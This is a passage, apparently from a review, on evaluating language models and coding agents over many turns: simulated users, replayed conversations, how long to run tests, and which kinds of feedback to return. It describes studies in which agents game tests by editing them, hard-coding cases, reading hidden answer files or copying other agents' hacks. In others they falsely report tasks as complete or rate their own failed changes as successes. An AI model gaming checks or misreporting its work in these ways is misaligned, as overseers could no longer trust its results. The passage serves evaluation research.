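None of this shows whether a test needs a user who reacts. Chen and colleagues investigated that question in *TurnFlow*, a benchmark of 490 scenarios from nine areas such as travel, health and personal finance. In one scenario, the owner of a bakery with two part-time employees and about $8,000 in monthly revenue describes a modest partnership with a nearby coffee shop. Over the next few messages, the plan grows to include deliveries at six every morning, a staffed counter in the coffee shop, catering, an online store and subscription boxes. She then asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model must recognise that all this is beyond the bakery's means instead of simply supplying a timetable.

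The simulated user produces each message in three steps. First, a language model reads the tested model's last reply and notes what the tested model did, what it asked and what it left open. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake, supplying a missing fact or moving on to the next stage of the plan. Finally, a language model writes that move as a message. The scenario sets the order of the stages, so conversations can differ in detail but still lead to the same final request.

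The researchers checked by hand whether this worked in 40 scenarios. A conversation counted as faithful if the user made the final request at the right point, disclosed every necessary fact and neither gave away the answer nor contradicted the scenario. The reactive user managed this in 35 conversations. A version with its moves chosen in advance managed it in 14, and a language model that received the whole scenario and improvised managed it in only 3. An evaluator who just tells a language model to play the user may therefore end up testing something other than what the scenario describes. (Whether simulated users resemble real people is a separate question.)

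For grading, a language model extracts evidence from the tested model's final reply, and fixed rules turn the evidence into a pass or a fail. In the current version of the benchmark, nine models each passed between 43% and 60% of the scenarios. They passed 87% to 96% of those that only required keeping track of changing facts, but averaged about 25% on scenarios with a growing plan like the bakery's.

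### Similar pass rates, different verdicts

Chen and colleagues compared four formats on 200 matched cases, using the original version of the scenarios. The pass rate was 32.5% in a fixed-history test, 35.0% in a replay test and 36.5% with the reactive user. It was 43.5% with a scripted user, who presented the facts through templates. The researchers think the script made the task easier because the templates never left out or blurred a fact.

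The fixed-history, replay and reactive results lie within eight cases of each other, but that doesn't establish that the cheaper formats are good enough, because a pass rate doesn't show which cases passed. The models passed 70 cases in the replay test and 73 with the reactive user. The two formats could have produced different verdicts on as few as 3 cases, if the passes overlapped as much as possible, or as many as 143, if they did not overlap at all.

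To see whether a recorded conversation affects the verdict, the researchers looked for scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed with the reactive user. They then tested one model with the other's conversation, in both a replay test and a fixed-history test. As a control, they tested models with their own conversations.

| Change in verdict | Reused user messages (replay) | Reused whole conversation (fixed history) |
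|---|---|---|
| From fail to pass, with the conversation of a model that passed | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| From pass to fail, with the conversation of a model that failed | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Any change, with the model's own conversation | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The low rates in the control suggest that neither chance nor simply reusing a conversation explains the changes. They probably occur because the user's messages reflect the replies that prompted them. If one model had warned the bakery's owner about the cost of a staffed counter, her next message might try to answer the warning. Another model that received this message would learn that there was a concern. In the fixed-history version, it would also see the warning itself.

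Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. For example, two models might disagree on 100 of 200 scenarios, with each passing 50 that the other fails. If one model is then given a replay test with the other's user messages, about 23 of its failures would become passes and about 27 of its passes would become failures, at the rates in the table. If nothing changes in the scenarios where the models agree, a quarter of its verdicts would be different, but its pass rate would fall by only two percentage points. The changed verdicts would matter a great deal to a developer who wants to know which situations the model handles badly, but hardly at all to someone who wants a rough average.

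The high rates apply only to cases that the researchers selected because the two models disagreed. In these cases, any change of verdict moves it towards the other model's result. Disagreement may also be more common in scenarios where a small change can alter the outcome. The error across a whole benchmark therefore depends on how often the models disagree, and replay does not get half of all verdicts wrong.

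### Failed conversations as single prompts

Another experiment in *TurnFlow* tested whether models failed because the scenarios were too hard in any format. Chen and colleagues took 320 cases in which a model had failed consistently with the reactive user. They merged all the user's facts, limits and the final request into one prompt, leaving out the model's earlier replies. The models then passed half of the cases. Chen and colleagues also merged conversations that models had consistently passed, to check whether the new format itself caused failures.

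| What the scenario tests | Failures that became passes | Passes that stayed passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of facts that change | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Respecting several limits at once | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Putting a firm rule before a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Noticing that a plan has grown too large | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Questioning a plan whose basis is in doubt | 1.6% | 13.6% |

In the cases with changing facts and multiple limits, the models could usually solve the problem but went wrong during the conversation. A single-turn test would have overstated how well they perform in use. By contrast, almost none of the failures on plans with a doubtful basis became passes when the task was given in a single prompt, so the conversation was not the main obstacle there. In one such case, a graduate asks whether a freelance business is viable, hears that the numbers do not add up and then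 asks for help with pitching to clients anyway.

Models had passed 22 conversations of this type, but only 3 remained passes after the turns were merged into one. The conversation may have helped in the other 19, because a model that raises a doubt early can return to it later. A single-turn test can apparently understate performance as well as overstate it.

### Coding agents over several turns

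A coding agent's first program can be correct and still break when the user asks for changes. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and a strong first turn did not guarantee resilience later.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 72 tasks that involve fixing bugs in existing software with help from a simulated developer. As in Codex, a turn includes all the agent's work up to its reply. The researchers ran hidden tests after every turn. Fifty of the tasks involve a single bug and allow up to five turns. The other 22 allow up to eight turns and involve two linked bugs, the second of which comes up after the agent has fixed the first.

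Each task comes with a fixed set of things the developer may say, including a clear and a vague description of the problem, and a correct and a mistaken idea of the cause. If the agent asks a question, the developer answers it. Otherwise, the developer brings up the most serious visible failure that the tests still detect.

Developers also vary in how clearly they describe the problem and in whether their opinion about the cause is correct, mistaken or absent. In one example, exported dates come out a day early because the software converts the time zone twice. One developer reports exactly that symptom and suspects the time zone, while another says only that the export looks off and blames the template. Some mistaken developers give way to a reasoned objection, but others insist until the agent produces evidence from a test or the code. Both kinds of mistaken developer send the same opening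 message, so only a test that responds to the agent's objection can distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues based the developer's changes of manner on 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. They drew a sequence of these changes for each task in advance, so that every agent would face the same one. The style of the developer's messages is therefore largely scripted, although their content depends on the agent's work.

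The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the agents had solved after different numbers of turns.

| Agent's model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 58.3 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1 | 36.1 | 51.4 | 56.9 |

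After one turn, Claude Fable 5.1 led and GPT-6-Astra was ninth of the eleven agents. By the eighth turn, GPT-6-Astra had taken the lead. A test that stopped after the first turn would have rated Grok-4.6 and Kimi-K3 as equals, with 13 tasks solved each, but Grok-4.6 finished with 58 and Kimi-K3 with 41.

The order at the top is much less certain. GPT-6-Astra's final lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is only four tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused some tasks, which counted as failures. A statistical test could separate only 5 of the 55 pairs of agents by the number of tasks solved in the first turn, and only 5 by the number solved by the end.

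The result after one turn also differs from an ordinary single-turn score, because the developer's opening message is often vague and does not yet mention the second bug. On a separate set of 42 ordinary single-turn tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 again led GPT-6-Astra, 78.6% to 61.9%, so its lead after one turn does not seem to depend on the vague openings.

Wu and colleagues also calculated a score that rewards speed. On a five-turn task, an agent earns 1 for a solution in the first turn, 0.2 for one in the fifth and 0 for none. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn. This score separated 17 pairs of agents, which suggests that how an agent reaches a solution can reveal differences that its first attempt and final result don't show.

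Another test used the same score to measure how much the developer's manner matters. Four agents repeated the 50 single-bug tasks with an ideal developer, who always described the problem clearly and had the right idea about its cause. Of the real sessions in which code changed, only 19% opened this way, and fewer than 1% stayed this way for five turns on the same problem.

Three of the agents scored lower with the more varied developer than with the ideal one: GPT-6-Astra (0.580 versus 0.656), DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash (0.562 versus 0.628) and Claude Opus 5 (0.668 versus 0.688). Kimi-K3 scored higher with the varied developer (0.470 versus 0.428). On the same bugs, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6-Astra by 0.032 with the ideal developer and by 0.088 with the varied one. Even in reactive tests, the choice of simulated user can change the measured gap between two agents.

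## How many rounds a test should run

Every closed-loop evaluation has a cut-off, the last round it allows. If a behaviour hasn't appeared by a cut-off at round 10, the run doesn't show whether it would have appeared in round 11. A longer test has the same limit at a later round. How much the later rounds matter depends on how the behaviour's per-round rate changes during a run, so an evaluator needs to record when the behaviour first appears as well as whether it appears.

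### Plotting the round of first occurrence

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and evaluators have borrowed their methods. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies these methods to conversations of up to eight rounds in which a model is pressured to give up a correct answer. The researchers recorded the round in which the model first abandoned that answer. If the model kept it for all eight rounds, they marked the run as censored, meaning any failure would have come later.

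Such a record requires an exact definition of the event. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) records a failure at the first turn when the safety score, on a scale from −3 to 3, drops below 2. A lower threshold would yield fewer and later failures. The curves in *Time-To-Inconsistency* exclude conversations in which the model's initial answer was wrong.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 sessions with the hotel's coding agent. Each session ends when the program passes all twenty tests or after three rounds.

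| Round | Sessions still going | First shortcuts | Correct programs | Per-round rate | Cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 24 | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 12 | 20% | 12% |

The evaluator can plot the last two columns against the round number. Rounds 2 and 3 produced six shortcuts each, but the per-round rate doubled in round 3 because half as many sessions were still running. Twelve sessions reached the cut-off with a program that still failed some tests. If the evaluator had let them continue, the cumulative rate would have ended between 12% and 24%.

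The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medicine, gives a different cumulative rate of 28%. It multiplies the shares of sessions that stayed clean in each round, 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and subtracts the result from 1. The estimate exceeds the possible maximum of 24% because the method treats an agent that has finished the job as if it could still take a shortcut later. That assumption is sensible for a conversation that the evaluator interrupted, but not for a completed task. The two calculations agree if every run continues until the behaviour appears or the run reaches the cut-off.

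### Flat, falling and rising rates

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considered the simplest case, in which an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each fixed increase in task length, called the half-life. The agent completes tasks of that length half the time, and tasks about a third as long 80% of the time. Ord measured length by how long a person would need, but the same mathematics applies to rounds.

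If the behaviour is rare and its per-round rate is flat, 200 runs of five rounds measure that rate about as well as 50 runs of twenty rounds. But five-round runs can't show whether the rate stays flat after round five, so some runs have to be longer.

A falling rate means most failures come early. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) found this in an experiment modelled on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one point and end the run, or wait for two points at the end. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, about 6% of agents took the point at the first step and about 17% had done so by the last. An evaluator who saw only the first step and assumed a constant rate would have predicted 72% by the last.

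The average hid three patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku failed at a low, nearly constant rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 failed mostly at the start. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had a second wave of failures late in the run, which a five-step test would have missed. Taking a point early harms no one, so the experiment is evidence about the shapes such curves can have, not about how often agents misbehave.

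The overall rate can also fall when the rate on each task stays constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks with different constant rates can produce the same curve as tasks whose rates fall. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of misbehaving in each round on half of its tasks and never misbehaves on the others. The overall rate is 10% in round 1. But runs on the risky tasks drop out as the model misbehaves, so the rate among the remaining runs is 5.8% in round 5 and 2.4% in round 10. A user with a risky task still faces a 20% risk in every round. Something like this probably contributed to the fall in the marshmallow experiment, where agents playing a child had almost nine times the odds of giving in at a given step as agents playing an adult.

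Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. In the example, the model misbehaves in about 45% of ten-round runs. If all tasks were alike, it would misbehave in both of two runs of the same task about 20% of the time, but with a mix of easy and hard tasks it does so 40% of the time. Zhao's method for separating the two explanations assumes that the runs are independent and that this mix does not change with run length.

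If the rate rises, a short test understates the risk, as it did for the hypothetical Model B. If the rate of new cases is still rising in the last few rounds, the test ends too early. A mix of tasks with constant rates can't produce a rise if all the clean runs stay in the test, but it can if some of them end early. When agents finish the easy tasks first, hard tasks make up more of what remains. If agents take more shortcuts on hard tasks, the overall rate rises even though the rate for each task stays the same.

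### Longer tests and longer tasks

An evaluator can lengthen a test by allowing more rounds on the same task. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) did this with 180 scenarios in which a simulated attacker tries to make an agent act unsafely. Raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4%. In scenarios designed to let errors build up over many steps, the share rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. Most of the unsafe behaviour therefore appeared within four turns, and how much more the extra rounds exposed depended heavily on the type of failure.

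*CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots, instead generates a separate set of 1,300 conversations for each of four lengths: one, three, five and seven turns. This is necessary if the length of the conversation affects how the simulated user behaves from the start. Otherwise, one set of seven-turn conversations would give results for all four lengths, because each conversation contains its own first, third and fifth turns.

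Making the task itself longer is riskier, because it can change the early rounds too. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The models did worse on these steps in the longer version every time. The longer version also had longer lists of data in its prompt, which seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. An evaluator who compares a three-step task with a six-step task can't assume that the difference arises in the last three steps.

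The same caution applies to *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025). Its main tests stop at three turns because experts had to check every conversation. In a trial with 50 tasks, the researchers extended the conversations to ten turns. For o4-mini, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 54% in a single turn to 48% after three turns and 38% after seven, and it was still 38% after ten. For DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 44% to 36%, 34% and 32% at the same points. Most of the decline came by turn seven, but a single task changes the share by two percentage points, so the trial can't show whether the decline had stopped.

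### Reward hacking after reflection

The earliest of these experiments provides some of the clearest evidence that single attempts can miss reward hacking. McKee-Reid and colleagues gave OpenAI models a checklist for an expensive computing job and asked them to record whether every item was complete. Some items were incomplete, but a model could earn a high reward only by falsely reporting that they were complete. After each low reward, the researchers told the model its score, and it reflected and tried again.

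GPT-4o-mini never made the false report in 10,240 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. Having more attempts per run can't explain the difference. The rate for a single attempt is very likely below 0.03%, and at that rate a run would need about 70 independent attempts to reach 2%. Runs in a closely related experiment by the same team had only five or ten. Other models went from about 1% or less in single attempts to as much as 97% with reflection.

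These were models from 2024, and the task left them no honest way to succeed. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often feedback leads to reward hacking when honest work is also rewarded. Even with reflection, no run succeeded at the most extreme task, which required a model to rewrite the program that computed its reward.

### Ten games in a row

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested newer models on tasks they could solve honestly. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds shortcuts to text-based games and automatically detects when an agent uses one. In the experiment on long runs, agents played Wordle, in which a player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. The agents could also look through a set of files, one of which contained the answer, and the software flagged any agent that opened that file. Each model did 20 runs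 of ten games, with all the earlier games in a run kept in the agent's memory.

GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the shortcut, often only after several games. A test with one game per run would have missed many of these cases. Once an agent had opened the file, it almost always did so again in later games.

Roth and colleagues conclude that hacking is emergent and requires exploration. But a late first hack doesn't by itself show that the rate of hacking was rising. If an agent had a flat 20% chance of looking for the file in each game, about half of its runs would still have no hacks after three games. To find out whether experience raises the rate, an evaluator could compare the fifth game of a run with a fifth game played without memory of the first four.

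The evidence that a first hack leads to others is stronger. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the file had helped in the previous game, and it considered trying the same approach again. Hacks may also cluster because some agents are more inclined to look through files in some runs than in others. An agent that first opens the file in game four and then opens it in every later game has hacked in seven games out of ten. Because those seven hacks are not independent, a first-occurrence curve correctly counts them as one.

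The instructions did not forbid the agents from reading other files, so a first look might just be curiosity. Curiosity is a weaker excuse for using the answer repeatedly.

Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in the ten-game runs, but twenty clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% per run. A separate Wordle experiment also suggests that these models were not especially honest, since they opened the file in every run when the instructions told them where it was and in none when they had to find it themselves. In the benchmark's main ranking, which covers a wider variety of games, Qwen3.6-Plus read hidden solutions in 12% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 1.8%. Those runs had only three games each, so for these two models, testing more kinds of games exposed more hacking than running longer tests did. The short runs may still understate hacking by models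 that take longer to discover a shortcut.

### Feedback after a failed first attempt

Hu and colleagues studied whether coding agents copy reward hacks from each other. They showed a clean agent three, five or ten programs that another agent had written for other tasks. That other agent had learned to cheat the tests, and many of its programs did so. The clean agent then wrote a program for a new task. In one version of the experiment, only its first program counted. In another, an agent whose program failed received the test report and could revise its work until a program passed, for up to eight rounds in total.

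The table gives the percentage of cases with a confirmed hack for each of five of the agents. The feedback columns include only tasks on which the agent's first program failed.

| Agent's model | First program, 3 examples | During feedback, 3 examples | First program, 10 examples | During feedback, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
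| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 48.4 | 17.4 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 26.6 | 84.9 | 17.9 |

The first three models almost never used the hack in their first programs, but adopted it noticeably more often after a failure. GPT-5.5's rate with ten examples is imprecise, with a standard deviation of almost ten percentage points across three repetitions, but it is still far above the roughly 3% that repeated chances alone would produce over eight independent attempts at 0.4% each.

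The columns don't cover the same tasks, however. A successful hack passes the tests and ends the session, so the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 hacked immediately are missing from the feedback columns, which makes it appear to improve with feedback. The remaining tasks are also harder on average, and GPT-5.5 might have hacked more often on these even without a test report. Fresh attempts at the same failed tasks would show how much of the increase is due to feedback. The 24.9% is also a share of only the tasks that reached feedback. If GPT-5.5's first program failed on one task in five, the hacks during feedback would affect about 5% of all tasks.

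Some models hardly changed. GPT-OSS-120B produced no confirmed hacks during feedback with these examples, but it produced them in 3% to 5% of cases when the examples came from an agent whose programs included more persuasive justifications for the hack. Running more rounds with the first set of examples might never have revealed this.

### Choosing a stopping point

When a task has a natural end, the evaluator can set the turn limit well beyond it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) allowed 40 turns for a task that the reference solution completes in six to eight steps. Claude needed at most nine turns and GPT-4.1 at most 28, so the limit never interrupted a run. A limit of ten turns would have been enough for the reference solution but would have cut off some of GPT-4.1's runs.

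The structure of the task can also show which rounds matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) linked up to seven steps of data analysis or programming into chains in which each step needed the previous step's results. Reward hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first that the agent can't check for itself because the grader uses hidden data. If this plausible explanation is right, a four-step test would end just before the step that most tempts the agent to cheat. But the average rate at length five was 8.1%, which is only about five of the 65 chains run at that length across 13 models.

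For open-ended work, the curve is useful only while enough runs are still clean. If only five clean runs remain at round 15 and none misbehaves, the true rate in that round could still be as high as 45%. An evaluator can start with more runs or report the curve only for rounds where enough clean runs remain. Longer runs also cost more, so the evaluator has to choose between a longer test and more runs.

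A first-occurrence curve doesn't suit every kind of reward hacking, because some of it is a matter of degree. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build programs such as databases. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers tracked the gap between the two scores as the agents revised their code. The typical gap never closed, and the worst gaps often grew. Some of this may be bad engineering rather than an attempt to game the tests, but either way, an evaluator can't count on extra rounds to repair a program that scores well only on the visible tests.

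A serious objection to long tests is that they create situations few users ever reach. One answer is to weight the misbehaviour rate at each length by the share of real conversations of that length. Suppose that 90% of conversations last five rounds, 9% last twenty and 1% last a hundred, and that the cumulative rates of misbehaviour at these lengths are 0.1%, 2% and 50%. Misbehaviour then occurs in about 0.8% of all conversations, and the hundred-round conversations account for almost two thirds of the cases. If the rate at a hundred rounds were only 5%, they would account for about a sixth. The evaluator can't know which rate is closer to the truth without running at least some very long tests.

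The objection is stronger if the test continues conversations that real users would have left. People who stay for a hundred rounds may have an unusually difficult problem, or may enjoy a chatbot that flatters them. A simulated user who keeps talking for a hundred rounds about an ordinary request represents neither group, so misbehaviour in such a test may be weak evidence of misbehaviour in real use. The objection is weaker for agents, which can go through hundreds of rounds without a user, as the agent that worked out the hidden answers in *EdgeBench* did.

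## Which kinds of feedback a test should return

A test can run for many rounds and still return only one kind of feedback, such as reports of failed program tests. A deployed model receives many kinds and may handle one well and another badly. Some researchers therefore vary the kind of feedback as well as the number of rounds.

### How feedback differs

The hotel's coding agent could receive feedback from at least six sources, and each could give it a different proxy objective.

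| Source | Example | Possible proxy objective |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | Two of the twenty tests fail | Passing the tests |
| Tool errors | The invoicing system rejects a file with a badly formatted date | Making the error go away |
| Users | The developer complains that the program is slow | Pleasing the developer |
| Audiences | Fewer guests finish booking after the agent rewords a page | Completed bookings |
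| Other agents | A reviewing agent asks for changes | The reviewer's approval |
| The model's own grading | The agent rereads its program and gives it 9 out of 10 | A high mark from itself |

Feedback from other agents can expose a model to its own habits. Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent saw programs by the agent before it, and every agent after the first ran on the same model. The first agent had learned to end the test program early and make it report success. On hard tasks, this trick became more common along the chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, even though only the second agent saw the first agent's programs. The justifications that came with the code also became more persuasive.

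Feedback also varies in form. In the *R³L* (2026) experiments, a simulated household returns 1 if the agent completes its task and 0 otherwise. A simulated shop returns a graded score, such as the percentage of requested attributes that the chosen product has. The agent also gets text, including error messages.

Feedback can also be accurate but incomplete, like the hotel's test reports, or false, like the planted wrong answers in *COBALT*.

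Finally, a deployed agent has to cope both with feedback that depends on what it does, such as the hotel's test reports, and with changes that would have happened anyway. A new tax on hotel stays, for example, changes the correct invoices regardless of what the agent has written.

### A single score or a fuller report

A single score can hide what went wrong. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models write a program to control ten players in a game. The players earn points by collecting apples, which regrow only if some players spend points on cleaning a river. A program that assigns too few cleaners can earn the same average score as one that assigns too many, but the two need opposite corrections.

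After each of three revisions, the model saw either the average score alone or the score with other measures, such as how equally the players shared the rewards. With the other measures, the total reward per step was 2.75 instead of 1.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.37 instead of 1.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second game, where the score alone was not ambiguous, the form of the feedback made little difference. There were only three runs per setting, but it is plausible that a model that seems bad at correcting itself has just received too little information.

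More detailed feedback can also give a model more to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulated repeated submissions designed to climb a leaderboard without real progress. When the feedback included results for separate categories, these submissions produced a false winner in 88% to 100% of simulations, depending on the benchmark. When it gave only a single overall score, they did so in 1% to 76%. The agent in *EdgeBench* similarly worked out hidden answers from feedback that gave a separate error for each number.

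Returning extra measures doesn't prevent cheating either. Gallego saw no reward hacking in the ordinary runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 found five attacks on the game when told to look for them. Some multiplied the reward by up to 59 and also improved the other measures.

### Tasks with no honest way to pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents cheat when the tests contradict the instructions. They altered the tests in two existing benchmarks, one with 103 hard programming puzzles and the other with 349 bugs from real software. In the "one-off" version of each task, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question.

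The researchers told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any pass breaks these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat, and the ideal score is zero. For the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers also removed any altered test that the known correct solution could pass.

The agents cheated mainly by editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, changing what counts as equal, or recording earlier calls so that the same question could get two answers. For example, GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text.

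Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by comparing a single submission with up to ten, returning the failed tests after each one. Across the eight models, allowing up to ten submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting bug tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the ordinary version of the benchmark from 80% to 83%.

The effect is modest. If each of ten submissions carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, 98% of runs would include cheating. Most runs that were clean with one submission evidently stayed clean with more. However, the comparison probably understates the effect of feedback. The agents could run the tests from a command line before submitting, so even the runs with one submission contained a feedback loop.

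Whether extra submissions are worthwhile depends on how often tests are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have contradictory tests. At the average rates, allowing ten submissions would add about 28 passes on the sound tasks and two or three cases of cheating on the others. But some of the 28 might also be cheating. When the researchers read some of the ordinary passes that an automated monitor had flagged, most were.

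### Instructions, access to the tests and a way out

Other features of the loop mattered much more than the number of submissions. The table gives GPT-5's cheating rate in several versions of the experiment.

| Tasks | Setup | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, conflicting tests | Loose instructions | 92% |
| Puzzles, conflicting tests | Strict instructions | 1% |
| Bugs, conflicting tests | Looser instructions | 66% |
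| Bugs, conflicting tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
| Bugs, conflicting tests | Strict instructions and an option to ask for human help | 9% |
| Bugs, one-off tests | Strict instructions | 76% |

The loosest instructions told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. It could not do both, so a pass is weaker evidence of misbehaviour there. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles when the instructions left out the demand to pass. With the strict wording, o3 cheated on 33%. These changes in wording made no significant difference to scores on the ordinary puzzles, so a standard benchmark would not have shown their effect on cheating.

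The option to ask for help also worked well for o3, whose cheating rate on the bug tasks fell from 49% to 12%, but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. An agent asked for help by submitting a set phrase, which ended the run immediately. In the basic setup, the instructions told agents to stop if the tests were flawed, but the software kept returning failed tests. The option therefore gave agents an honest way to finish and removed later opportunities to cheat. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

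Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it lowered scores on the ordinary benchmark. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored those scores. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not stop an agent from writing special cases.

All of these models date from 2025. *CheatBench* (2026) found that frontier agents still cheat often on tasks from mathematical research to office work, but that doesn't mean the effect of extra submissions is still five percentage points.

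### Feedback with wrong answers

In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent could read the tests and notice that they were wrong. Chen and colleagues made the errors harder to notice in *COBALT*. For each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected answers of two visible tests. After each attempt, the model saw only one failed test, which might be accurate or wrong, and it could edit only its own program.

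In one problem, a program had to recognise prime numbers, but the swapped tests counted 0 as prime and 2 as not prime. Over two revisions, the model complied with both. Another problem involved a shopper who can steal items only while the checkout assistant is busy. For three items that took no time to scan, one wrong test listed the correct bill as 0 instead of 111. The model rewrote its correct program so that the shopper could leave without going through the checkout.

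The table shows the percentage of programs that passed accurate hidden tests. The last two rows show versions of a small model that Chen and colleagues trained to revise code.

| Model | 1st program | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained without wrong tests | 47.0 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 41.4 |
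| Qwen3 8B, trained with some wrong tests | 47.7 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 tended to follow the last test it had seen. It would make a program worse to satisfy a wrong test, fail an accurate one, and then undo the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered less often, although it improved steadily when all the tests were accurate. The gap between the two models was 11 percentage points after the second program and 20 after the third, so the comparison depends on when the evaluation stops.

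Much of this behavior, which Chen and colleagues call in-context reward hacking, looks more like misplaced trust in the tests. For most models, the new program solved a different problem in 40% to 70% of the cases the researchers identified, as in the checkout example. The models often seemed to conclude that they had misread the task. Programs that simply added a special case for the wrong test were rarer. A person who trusted the tests might make the same mistake, so a high failure rate here doesn't show that a model would knowingly cheat.

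Training on wrong tests made the small model more robust, but the evaluation used the same kind of swapped answers as the training, so it can't show whether the model would resist other false feedback, such as a user's confident but wrong claim. The training also seemed to make the model slightly slower to accept correct feedback on a separate benchmark.

### Changes that happen whatever the model does

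*ClawMark* (2026) tests agents on office work lasting two to six simulated working days. Overnight, the software adds emails, moves appointments or edits spreadsheets, and notifies the agent of only some of these changes. The changes don't depend on the agent's actions, so the evaluator can prepare them in advance and give every agent the same ones. This avoids the main problem with replayed user messages, which were written in response to another model's replies.

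In the 73 tasks that last exactly three days, six of the seven models scored lower on the second day than on the first. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 80.6 to 69.0. The second day's work may have been harder, since no version of the tasks kept the office the same overnight. More direct evidence comes from checks on whether agents had noticed an unannounced change. Agents failed 56.5% of these, compared with 31.6% of all checks.

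These results mostly measure attention and competence, but one case has more to do with pressure. A car insurance claimant pressed the agent for quick approval on Thursday, but the technical report the agent needed would not arrive until Friday. Kimi K2.5 approved the claim on Thursday, although it passed seven other checks on that day's work. A test that supplied all the documents at once could not have caught this premature approval.

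### Agents that grade their own work

When an agent judges its own progress, its output and its feedback can contain the same mistake. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to attract more signups from simulated visitors. In each run, the agent proposed six changes, and the software undid any that the evaluator rejected. The evaluator was either the agent itself, a stronger model that could read the website's files but not see the signups, or a program that measured signups.

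| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The website started with 33.3 signups on average. The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, but 56% of them did not raise signups. In one run, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer testimonials and other plausible features, and signups fell to 91, although the agent recorded three more successes.

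The evaluator in the last row made perfect decisions by design, because it accepted a change only if signups rose. The stronger model made mistakes on the first task because the files did not show how visitors would react. On a second task, where it could check every requirement by reading the files, it accepted no useless changes.

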